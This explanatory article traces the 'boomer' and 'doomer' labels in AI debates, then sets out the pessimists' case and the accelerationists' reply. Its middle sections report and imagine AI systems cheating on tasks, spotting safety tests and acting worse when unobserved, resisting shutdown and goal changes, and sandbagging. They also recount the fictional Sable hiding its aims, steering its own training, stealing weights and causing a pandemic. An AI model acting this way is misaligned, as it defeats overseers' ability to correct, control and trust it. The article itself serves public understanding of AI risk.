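# Boomers and doomers in the AI debate: what each camp believes and how the labels are used

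## What "boomer" and "doomer" mean in arguments about AI

Journalists use "doomer" for someone who fears that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and "boomer" for someone who looks forward to what AI will bring, plays down the danger and opposes slowing its development. "Boomer" in this sense does not refer to age. When WKMS (2023), a public radio station in Kentucky, aired an interview about the two terms in November 2023, the presenter told listeners that she did not mean baby boomers.

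The argument depends on how capable AI may become. A common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), repeated in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, is a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. Definitions differ, so people can disagree about whether a given model is AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every such task. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. According to a summary published in Salon (2024), pessimists think that AGI without alignment would most likely kill everyone, and that a pause or ban would allow time to solve the problem. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

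### How "doomer" reached AI

The word *doomer* is centuries old. Merriam-Webster's entry gives two early meanings, a person who pronounces a legal sentence and a person who foretells bad outcomes, and quotes a late sixteenth-century play by Robert Greene.

By the end of the 1990s, "doomer" had become the name of a camp. On This Day Pre-Y2K's *Y2K Glossary* defines a doomer as someone who predicted that the millennium bug, a fault in the way older software stored dates, would cause severe breakdowns. On 3 January 2000, when the power was still on, Ken Winters complained in an online discussion group that the doomers had had a head start of three to five years in writing books and building up scenarios (On This Day Pre-Y2K, 2000). The doomers had their own insult, "polly", for people who expected little trouble. It came from the relentlessly cheerful heroine of the children's book *Pollyanna*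 (On This Day Pre-Y2K).

Forums about peak oil, the point after which world oil production starts to fall, popularized the word. Barry Popik, who collects the histories of words, traces it there to 23 February 2005, when a member of one forum proposed ranking the others by outlook. An optimist expected no effects, a moderate expected "significant effects but we will live", and a doomer thought it was all over for the human race. Popik believes that people had rarely used the word before then, but the posts about the millennium bug make that doubtful. His examples are more useful as evidence of what the word meant. Five weeks after the ranking, another member objected when a colleague called himself a doomer, arguing that nobody who believed effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts.

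That disagreement continued. In Peak Oil Debunked's *CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006), a pseudonymous convert divided his former allies into "fatalists", who thought nothing could be done, and "powerdowners", who claimed to have a plan for winding down industrial civilisation. He added that doomers used "optimist" for anyone who did not think collapse and mass death were inevitable. In *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (2010), the permaculture writer Toby Hemenway recalled that hundreds of readers wrote to tell him he was naive after he suggested that oil depletion might bring "merely" widespread unemployment and hardship. Many people in the movement nonetheless disliked being called doomers.

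The pairing of "doomer" with "boomer" came from a cartoon. According to Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018), an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a drawing of a depressed, hopeless 23-year-old man on 16 September 2018, as a contrast to an existing character, the "30-year-old boomer". MEL Magazine's *4chan's 'Doomer' Memes Are a Strange Frontier in Online Extremism* describes the boomer as a contented man on a riding lawnmower who trades cryptocurrency and cannot see that his life is not all that great. In the magazine's account, "boomerism" includes trust that nothing can stop humanity from improving, while the doomer is sure that nothing can change. Related characters included a gloomer, a zoomer and a bloomer, and the investor Reid Hoffman later sorted people in the AI debate into doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers. The cartoons paired an optimistic boomer with a hopeless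 doomer five years before the press applied the words to AI, but there is no evidence that the headline writers of 2023 had the cartoons in mind.

Younger people use the phrase "OK boomer" to dismiss the opinions of their elders. It drew wide attention in November 2019, and Merriam-Webster thinks it probably influenced the modern use of "doomer". Buckley (2022), in *‘OK Doomer’ and the Climate Advocates Who Say It’s Not Too Late*, reported for the New York Times on young climate activists who were fighting the idea that it was too late to turn things around. They feared that despair would lead to inaction and so fulfil itself. Some advocates called their stance "OK, Doomer", which Buckley explained as a riff on the older phrase. A year earlier, Szumer (2021), in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation*, had described "doomism", the conviction that nobody can now prevent the collapse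 of civilisation, as a new archenemy of the climate movement.

In the climate debate, people who said "doomer" mostly agreed that the danger was grave and wanted more done about it. In the AI debate, the word more often comes from people who think the danger is imaginary or overblown, and they use it for campaigners who want more done. It was in use by spring 2023, soon after an open letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Proof In Progress' newsletter of 9 April, *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023), called critics of ChatGPT "AI doomers". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that "AI Doomerism" was becoming mainstream and that the panic, rather than AI, was out of control.

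### Who paired the words

An older debate about population used the similar labels "boomster" and "doomster." American Institute for Economic Research's *Boomsters 1, Doomsters 0* (1993) described a $1,000 wager between an ecologist and an economist over whether the world's growing population was running out of resources, and counted it as a win for the economist's side. EBSCO's *The Ultimate Resource Argues in Favor of Population Growth* calls followers of the economist Julian Simon "boomsters" and followers of the biologist Paul Ehrlich "doomsters."

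The earliest dated use of the terms for AI found so far is a subheading in The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, published on 19 November 2023, two days after the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive. The presenter of the WKMS interview credited the magazine with the terms on 21 November. Within days, both terms appeared in the headline of another article, the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, in which Gina Helfrich objected that dividing the debate into two camps was too simple.

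The Economist has a good claim to have spread the pair, but it is much less certain that it coined it. The rhyme is easy, "doomer" was already common in AI circles, and somebody may well have made the joke earlier in a post that archive searches don't find.

### Three beliefs under one word

A person can earn the name "AI doomer" by holding any of three quite different beliefs, which AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page written for newcomers to the subject, sets apart:

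- Extinction caused by AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it.
- Extinction is highly probable, though still worth trying to avoid.
- Extinction is inevitable, and trying to prevent it is pointless.

Many researchers and the heads of some AI companies hold the mildest of these views. AISafety.info illustrates it with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which asked governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Its examples of people who hold the "highly probable" view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. AISafety.info names nobody who holds the "inevitable" view and considers such fatalism about AI uncommon.

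Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is a doomer only in the loosest of the word's three senses, a person who thinks extinction is plausible enough to act on. Even in that sense, she must also be willing to give something up because of the risk, such as speed or money.

Someone who thinks AI has a 95% chance of causing human extinction may still spend their career trying to prevent it. Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is above 95%, has done so for decades, so calling him a fatalist misrepresents what he believes.

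The person who has given up is the oddest case. He is what "doomer" means in the climate debate and in the cartoon, but on a strict reading he holds neither of the milder views, since both include the belief that prevention is worth the effort. His despair also doesn't depend on a particular probability of extinction. He might put it at 60% and be convinced that nothing anyone does will change it, while someone who puts it at 95% collects signatures to help prevent it. Members of the peak-oil forum had the same dispute about the man with the book and the hundreds of posts. A probability cannot settle it, because giving up reflects a belief about what effort can achieve.

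Merriam-Webster's entry for "doomer" mixes different meanings of the word. It defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that nothing can be done. But its AI example, from a January 2025 news story, is about prominent supporters of a California bill to regulate AI, whom critics had labelled "AI doomers". People who back a bill plainly think that something can be done. When a writer calls somebody an AI doomer, the safest guess is that the person holds the mildest view on the list, though the word also suggests hopelessness because of its other uses.

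Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, has proposed replacing "doomer" with labels based on how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. His scheme, reproduced by AISafety.info, calls a person below 2% a "fractionalist", one between 2% and 20% "AGI-wary", one between 20% and 80% "AGI-alarmed" and anyone higher "AGI-grim". He uses separate labels for views on whether and when to build AGI, since two equally worried people may want different policies. None of these terms has caught on.

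"Doomer" also has less common uses that have nothing to do with extinction. People sometimes apply it to the claim that AI will doom artists to unemployment, or to the claim that AI is doomed to remain weak. The latter is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning, since the pessimists' fear depends on AI becoming very strong. "Doomer" can also mean someone who is gloomy about technology in general, though many AI doomers think technology is usually good and regard AI as an exception.

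### What a p(doom) figure measures

The percentages in such conversations are called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term appears to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and it reached the newspapers in 2023. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that the figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly the speaker expects AI to cause an existential catastrophe. It does not come from counting past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct. Similarly, someone can give a sports team a 20% chance of beating an opponent it has never played. Although the word "doom" can suggest something inevitable, a p(doom) of 20% means a 20% chance that the catastrophe happens, not a 20% chance that nobody can stop it.

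Two people's estimates of the probability of doom may measure different things. Some speakers count only human extinction, while others include a lasting dystopia. Some mean doom by a certain date, such as 2040. Some count only disasters caused by a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, while others include catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. Isaac King, whose criticisms AISafety.info summarises, also thinks that announcing a high number has become a way for people to show which social group they belong to.

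In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that building it would cause human extinction. A reporter could accurately give either number as his p(doom).

The conditions attached to a p(doom) estimate matter as much as the outcomes it covers. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Leaving other AI disasters aside, her p(doom) for the century is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Ben is sure that superintelligence is coming and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so his p(doom) is also 10%, though he disagrees with Ann about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. If an interviewer asks instead how likely catastrophe is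 *once superintelligence exists*, Ann will answer 50% and Ben 10%. Speakers do not always say which question they are answering. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, did so in October 2026, when he gave 50% on the condition that somebody creates superintelligence.

A person's estimate of the risk also depends on how much they defer to people who disagree. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, said his own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but he lowered his estimate to between 10% and 20% to account for the views of others. This moves him from "alarmed" to "wary" on Bensinger's scale.

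Numbers are more precise than labels such as "optimist." Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her p(doom). Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. Many people whom the press calls doomers would accept that figure.

### "Boomer" and the words that compete with it

Definitions of "boomer" vary too. David Kiron, an editor at MIT Sloan Management Review, said on WKMS that boomers see AI as changing the world for the better. The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*, which summarizes The Economist's article, links boomers to the view that regulation should not hinder technological progress. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Boomers vs. Doomers* describes them as people who see only AI's benefits.

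Whether one person can be both a boomer and a doomer depends on which definitions are used. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also sees a 10% chance that it kills everyone is a boomer by Kiron's description and a doomer in the mildest sense. Only definitions that require a boomer to dismiss the danger or oppose restrictions would exclude this person from the boomers.

"Accelerationist" is narrower because it names a policy. According to Salon, accelerationists expect AGI to bring something like utopia by default, so they think research should go faster. Some belong to an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"). Unlike "boomer", "accelerationist" is a word people choose for themselves. The Free Press, for example, quoted the writer Justin Murphy as a "self-described accelerationist". "Techno-optimist" is broader and covers a hopeful view of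 technology as a whole. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) applies the term to Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and sets "accelerationists" against "doomers" in its opening line. It appeared on the same day The Economist published its own pair of labels.

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the accelerationists' insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down. It too concerns policy, so a trade unionist who wants AI held back to protect jobs is a decel even if he has never thought about extinction.

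In August 2023, Emmett Shear called himself a doomer about AI and "basically e/acc" about everything else, according to the magazine Dazed. He ran OpenAI for a few days during the upheaval that November. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a forum post that objects to the term, notes that few people apply it to themselves. Kiron, The Economist and the Marketing AI Institute all use "boomer" to describe other people, and none cites anyone who calls themselves one.

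"Booster", meaning an enthusiastic promoter, covers much the same people as "boomer" and avoids confusion with the baby-boom generation. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, contrasted doomers with boosters, then described himself as a Boomer by birth who was bored with both. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* also uses "booster", and adds a camp of "realists" who worry about the harm AI does now.

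"Boomer" is still used alongside other names for AI optimists. The Marketing AI Institute was still pairing boomers with doomers in late 2025. Around the same time, Elgan (2025), in *Who's right — the AI zoomers or doomers?*, preferred "zoomers" for people who expect great benefits and play down the risks. Without a count of the words in print, nobody can say which of these names is most common in 2026. "Doomer" has had no comparable rival. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, had blamed consumers' dislike of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

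## The pessimists' case that advanced AI could end in catastrophe

Most people the press calls doomers make some version of the same argument. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nobody knows how to align it. A misaligned system would have reason to protect itself and to take resources that people need. If people resisted, they would lose and would not get another chance. Pessimists differ widely in how confident they are in these claims, and some reject parts of the argument.

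The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 sums up what the pessimists agree on. It puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI's *The Problem* describes as the three most cited living AI scientists. People with such different interests could all sign it because it gives no probability and proposes no policy.

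The best-known full version of the argument is the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recalled praise for the book from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio. The "it" in the title is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, Soares compared the title to a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. In his comparison, a tree might catch the bus, but sensible passengers stop it before they argue about the exact odds.

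### AI will not stop at human level

MIRI sees no reason for progress to stall at the level of the best human scientists. Evolution could not keep enlarging the human brain because a wider birth canal would have made it hard to walk upright, but a company that wants ten times the computing power can buy more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days, without studying any human games. AI can also help design better AI, so each improvement may speed up the next.

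The obvious objection is that progress may slow down. It was especially popular in late 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks saying that the doomers' story had been wrong. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replied in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that public opinion swings between gloom and excitement while measured ability rises smoothly. Later that year, he noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Events have favoured the pessimists on continued progress, the step in their argument that most accelerationists accept.

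### Training does not reliably instil the intended goals

Engineers train a modern AI rather than write its goals into it. They start with billions of random numbers, the model's weights, and run an automatic procedure that nudges each number up or down according to how good the model's output was. After billions of rounds, the output is intelligent. Engineers can measure the model's behavior but cannot determine its aims from the weights, so pessimists describe such systems as "grown" rather than built.

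Their favourite comparison for AI training is evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without understanding winter. Evolution could produce a crude urge to hoard far more easily than an ability to plan ahead. Similarly, people like sweet things because sweetness once signalled nourishment, and they later became clever enough to invent sweeteners that contain none. A chatbot's training has the same weakness. An answer that helps the user and one that merely pleases them often earn the same reward, so training may produce an urge to flatter. Yudkowsky and Soares think it already has, with dangerous results for users close to psychosis.

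MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Stories about a genie that grants careless wishes assume this problem has been solved, but MIRI thinks companies are nowhere near solving it.

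One objection to the pessimists' case is that today's chatbots are mostly helpful and have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Amodei thinks that models pick up a range of humanlike characters from those texts and that later training selects among them. A company can then aim for a good character instead of a single correct goal, and Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution for that purpose. The pessimists answer that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. MIRI's example is a tiger that has learned to avoid the whip by not eating its trainer, but does not care whether the trainer lives.

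Some of Amodei's own evidence supports the tiger comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model to make it believe it was unobserved, it behaved worse. In another experiment, which used the company's real training environments, researchers told Claude not to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway and then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad character. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was welcome, but hardly anyone would have predicted the problem. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems.

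### Almost any goal makes survival and resources useful

Pessimists argue that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if we can't predict its goals. Agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful, just as drivers with different destinations nearly all stop for fuel. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Human Progress quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro for the point that more resources help with nearly any goal.

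According to *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the book's website, a superintelligence would have reasons to do the following, whatever it ultimately aimed at:

- avoid shutdown, since it could not finish its work if somebody switched it off;
- improve its own software and move to more powerful computers;
- acquire energy, materials and money;
- stop people from building a rival superintelligence, with which it would have to share or fight.

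MIRI adds that such a system would resist any attempt to change its goals, because a version with new goals would no longer serve the old ones. That would make a bad first result hard to correct. The system would not need feelings to have goals. MIRI uses "goal" to mean only that a system keeps adjusting its actions to bring about a particular outcome, as the chess program Stockfish does. The system could also harm people without hating them, just as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, even though most of them wish orangutans well.

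Sceptics such as Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun see no reason why intelligence should bring a drive to dominate. Amodei, who does fear catastrophe, thinks the argument wrongly assumes a machine that relentlessly pursues one narrow goal. Real models have a mix of inclinations, he adds, and people who reason from first principles about what training will produce have often been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they expect such a mix, and that a system with ten million odd preferences can still satisfy more of them with more resources. MIRI also points out that companies pay for persistence, because long projects require getting round obstacles.

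AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) retells the book's example of such persistence. In a test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into computers and retrieve files, but one of the target servers was not running because of a programmer's mistake. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task. The argument for catastrophe requires a system that persists in pursuing aims nobody gave it, whereas o1 was pursuing a task that people had set.

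### A more capable system could defeat human resistance

MIRI asks its readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. Each week would give this nation about 192 years of thought. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up as much, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But it argues that good planning and simulation reduce the number of experiments needed, and that very small machines or engineered microbes can run them quickly. People can expect such a nation to win without foreseeing its plan, just as a spectator who cannot guess the next move of the chess program Stockfish can still be sure that it will beat a human opponent.

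Pessimists describe several ways an AI could do harm without a physical body. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that an AI could cause chaos merely by talking to people, and that it could design viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system to begin by paying or blackmailing people to act for it. They mention a language model that used its own X account to request money from its followers to rent a server. According to AI Frontiers, the model came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

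The strongest reply is that people would have powerful AIs on their side too. Amodei doubts this would be enough, because companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may fail together, and because some weapons are much easier to attack with than to defend against. Other optimists appeal to the economic law of comparative advantage, under which even someone better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue.

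### There may be no second try

Engineers usually learn from failures. MIRI doubts that they can do so with advanced AI, because the behavior of a system too weak to take over may not show how one that could succeed would act. Similarly, watching a candidate for high office play a board game would not show whether he would abuse real power, particularly if he knew he was being watched. A capable system with the wrong goals could behave well until it no longer had to. Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity.

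Many intermediate systems will come before any superintelligence, however, and their failures may teach people a good deal. A review in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions the book leaves open. In an interview reported in Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, Hinton likened the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to the accident at Three Mile Island, and predicted a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. He had in mind something like a huge power failure or a week without a working financial system, which people could recover from and which would make them pay attention.

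MIRI replies that a warning of a problem does not provide a way to fix it. It adds that some problems will appear only in systems powerful enough to be dangerous, and that a careful company will not stop a careless one by stopping its own work. Soares compares the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but will not produce the elixir of immortality.

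The argument depends most on this step, because the earlier steps lead to extinction only if people cannot recover from the first serious failure. If they can survive it and correct the mistake, an AI with the wrong goals is an engineering problem, though perhaps a very expensive one.

### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates its whole argument with a story about an imaginary AI named Sable. Galvanic, the company that trained Sable, sets it to work on a batch of hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. Sable thinks mostly in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of words. It produces a hundred vectors a second on each chip, or more than a trillion in total. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story, quotes the authors' comparison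 with human thought. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think as much.

Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using methods that all worked on earlier models. But during its long run Sable develops new ways of thinking, and a safeguard that should have raised the alarm does not. Sable's inclinations are no longer what Galvanic intended. The company is about to train it further on its answers, which could change those inclinations again, so Sable repeats certain thoughts in its solutions so that the training will strengthen them. It solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture still unproven when the book came out, but it withholds the proof because success would draw attention.

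Copies of Sable then break into Galvanic's computers and replace the weights of Sable-mini, the smaller model the company is preparing. Sable also builds an obedient version of itself with expertise in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows in several waves. Galvanic's safeguards fail for the first time on a system the company can no longer retrain.

A story cannot show how likely its events are. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose a slow, comprehensible course of events, and that a sudden leap to superintelligence would have been just as realistic but harder to believe. The video gives Sable fewer exotic abilities. It reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, because the video's makers think that stronger versions of existing models might be dangerous enough. In both versions, a lot has to go Sable's way. The alarm must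 fail, and Galvanic must overlook a break-in on its own computers. A reader who thinks one of these events is very unlikely doubts the corresponding step of the general argument.

### How likely, and how soon

Differences in confidence at each step compound into larger differences at the end. Suppose two people each choose one probability to apply to all five steps, assuming at each step that the previous ones hold. If the first person chooses 98%, the chance that all five hold is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If the second chooses 63%, it is about 10%. Both think every step is more likely than not, but only the first expects extinction. MIRI would object that this calculation understates the danger, because it thinks many different routes lead to disaster and closing one would not be enough.

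MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% unless governments act soon and forcefully. Soares gave a lower figure in an interview released on 21 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 50% and that he has paid nothing into his pension for a decade. The two figures are compatible because his covers only the next ten years and allows for the possibility that governments will act, which he still hopes they will.

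Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, though he thinks nobody knows how to work out a sensible figure. Two years earlier, his impression was that the risk was above 50%, but that figure had no ten-year limit, so the lower number does not show that he has become less worried.

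Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% in 2023 but has since relied less on numbers. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he calls the present course Russian roulette and thinks human-level AI might be only a few years away. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to escape human control were "on the horizon". Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, which covers more than extinction. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that the odds of coming through are good if people act decisively. He expects AI to outdo people at almost everything within a few years, perhaps one or two.

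*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is a forecast in the form of a story. A fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027, and progress then far outpaces anyone's ability to check it. When signs appear that the newest system is deceiving its makers, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on for fear of a Chinese rival, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives with a small committee in control of the technology. The team chose 2027 as the single most likely year, though some members thought a later date had better than even odds. Kokotajlo had put his p(doom) at 70% in 2024.

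Pessimists also disagree about what would go wrong. MIRI and *AI 2027* both describe a system that hides its aims while it gains power. Bengio worries most about agency, meaning AI that acts in the world rather than only answering questions. Amodei thinks a model might turn destructive without seeking power. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or mistake the world for a video game in which it has to beat every other player. He also gives much more weight than MIRI does to disasters that people would cause with an obedient AI, above all biological attacks and a dictator seizing power.

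### From a worldwide ban to safety tests

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, to last at least until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity. As a first step it proposes an "off switch", under which governments would track specialised AI chips, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and agree in advance how to shut it down. Soares thinks an agreement between the United States and China to treat chips like the material for nuclear bombs would be enough, since training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre by air strike if a country broke such limits.

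Hinton's proposals are milder. He wants to slow the race and to keep companies from letting AI design its own successors until strict rules are in place, he told a British broadcaster in an interview summarised in 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. He also wants a regulator, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would make companies show before release that a model's benefits outweigh its harms (Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*). He thinks long-term safety depends on building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child, but nobody knows how to do that, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out. Bengio has founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *AI 2027* presents its story as a forecast and says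 that its happier ending is not a recommendation.

At the start of 2026, Amodei asked for little more than transparency laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices and test results. Within months he wanted mandatory testing by outsiders, similar to aircraft certification. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or withdraw a model that failed. He accepts that AI may one day need stricter measures, like those for nuclear materials.

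The disagreement is partly about persuasion. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes two factions in his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Those who favour gradual measures think moderation preserves their access to government and industry. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a plain warning. Alexander believes both are sincere, and that each also happens to think its own message is better publicity.

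### Why some pessimists build AI

Amodei fears catastrophe but runs a company that builds the technology, because he thinks nobody can stop it. He argues that the method is simple enough that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian governments would continue. In his view, a careful company can at least invent safety methods that its rivals copy and support laws that bind them all. He also wants democracies to deny their rivals chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully. In September 2026 he went further and called on the industry to slow down, Mediafax reports.

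Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were locked in a race to get there first. Hinton praises Anthropic's openness about the danger, but he does not accept competition with China as a reason to continue.

MIRI's more fundamental objection is that nobody gains by building a superintelligence first if nobody can control it. In that case, a responsible company in a democracy would kill everyone just as surely as a reckless one in a dictatorship. Amodei's position makes sense only if careful work has a fair chance of success. He and Soares also disagree about what governments can enforce, although both start from advanced AI's need for enormous numbers of chips. Amodei would use that need to hold rivals back,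 which doesn't require their consent, while Soares would use it to hold everyone back, which requires the United States and China to accept monitoring. Amodei does not see how anyone could persuade an authoritarian government to accept it. Soares answers that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.

### What they hope for

Even Soares, who wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, would let specialised work on cancer and safer self-driving cars continue. MIRI believes people could in principle build a superintelligence that does what they intend, but thinks the research might take generations. If the dangers do not materialise, Amodei expects a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, and possibly much longer lives.

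Hinton told The Guardian in November 2026 that he was not a doomer. In Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian report of the interview, he spoke of a wonderful future and "radical abundance" if people manage the risks. He added that humanity might have been better off if it had never developed AI.

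## The accelerationists' case for building AI faster

Accelerationists hope for much the same future as Hinton and Amodei, in which diseases are cured and people are much richer, but they think delaying it would do too much harm. Some of them think the talk of extinction is nonsense. Others accept that AI might kill everyone and still think building it quickly is the better choice. An argument against one position often doesn't refute the other.

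Marc Andreessen argues for building AI faster by dismissing the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023, he called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error", because a program is not alive and wants nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of AI, is the best-known person to make the case while accepting that the danger may be very large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait given that danger.

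### The manifesto and the physics of e/acc

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the accelerationists' most quoted text. It argues that everything good comes from economic growth, which has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited, it concludes that growth must come from technology. It presents AI as the most general technology, a "universal problem solver", so slowing AI would slow everything. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability" among the names of what he sees as a sixty-year campaign against technology. The first two names on his list of "patron saints" are the online pseudonyms @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

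Beff Jezos and bayeslord were among the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort and has funded much work on AI risk. According to the podcast Bankless, Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the AI company Extropic. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) derives the movement's politics from thermodynamics.

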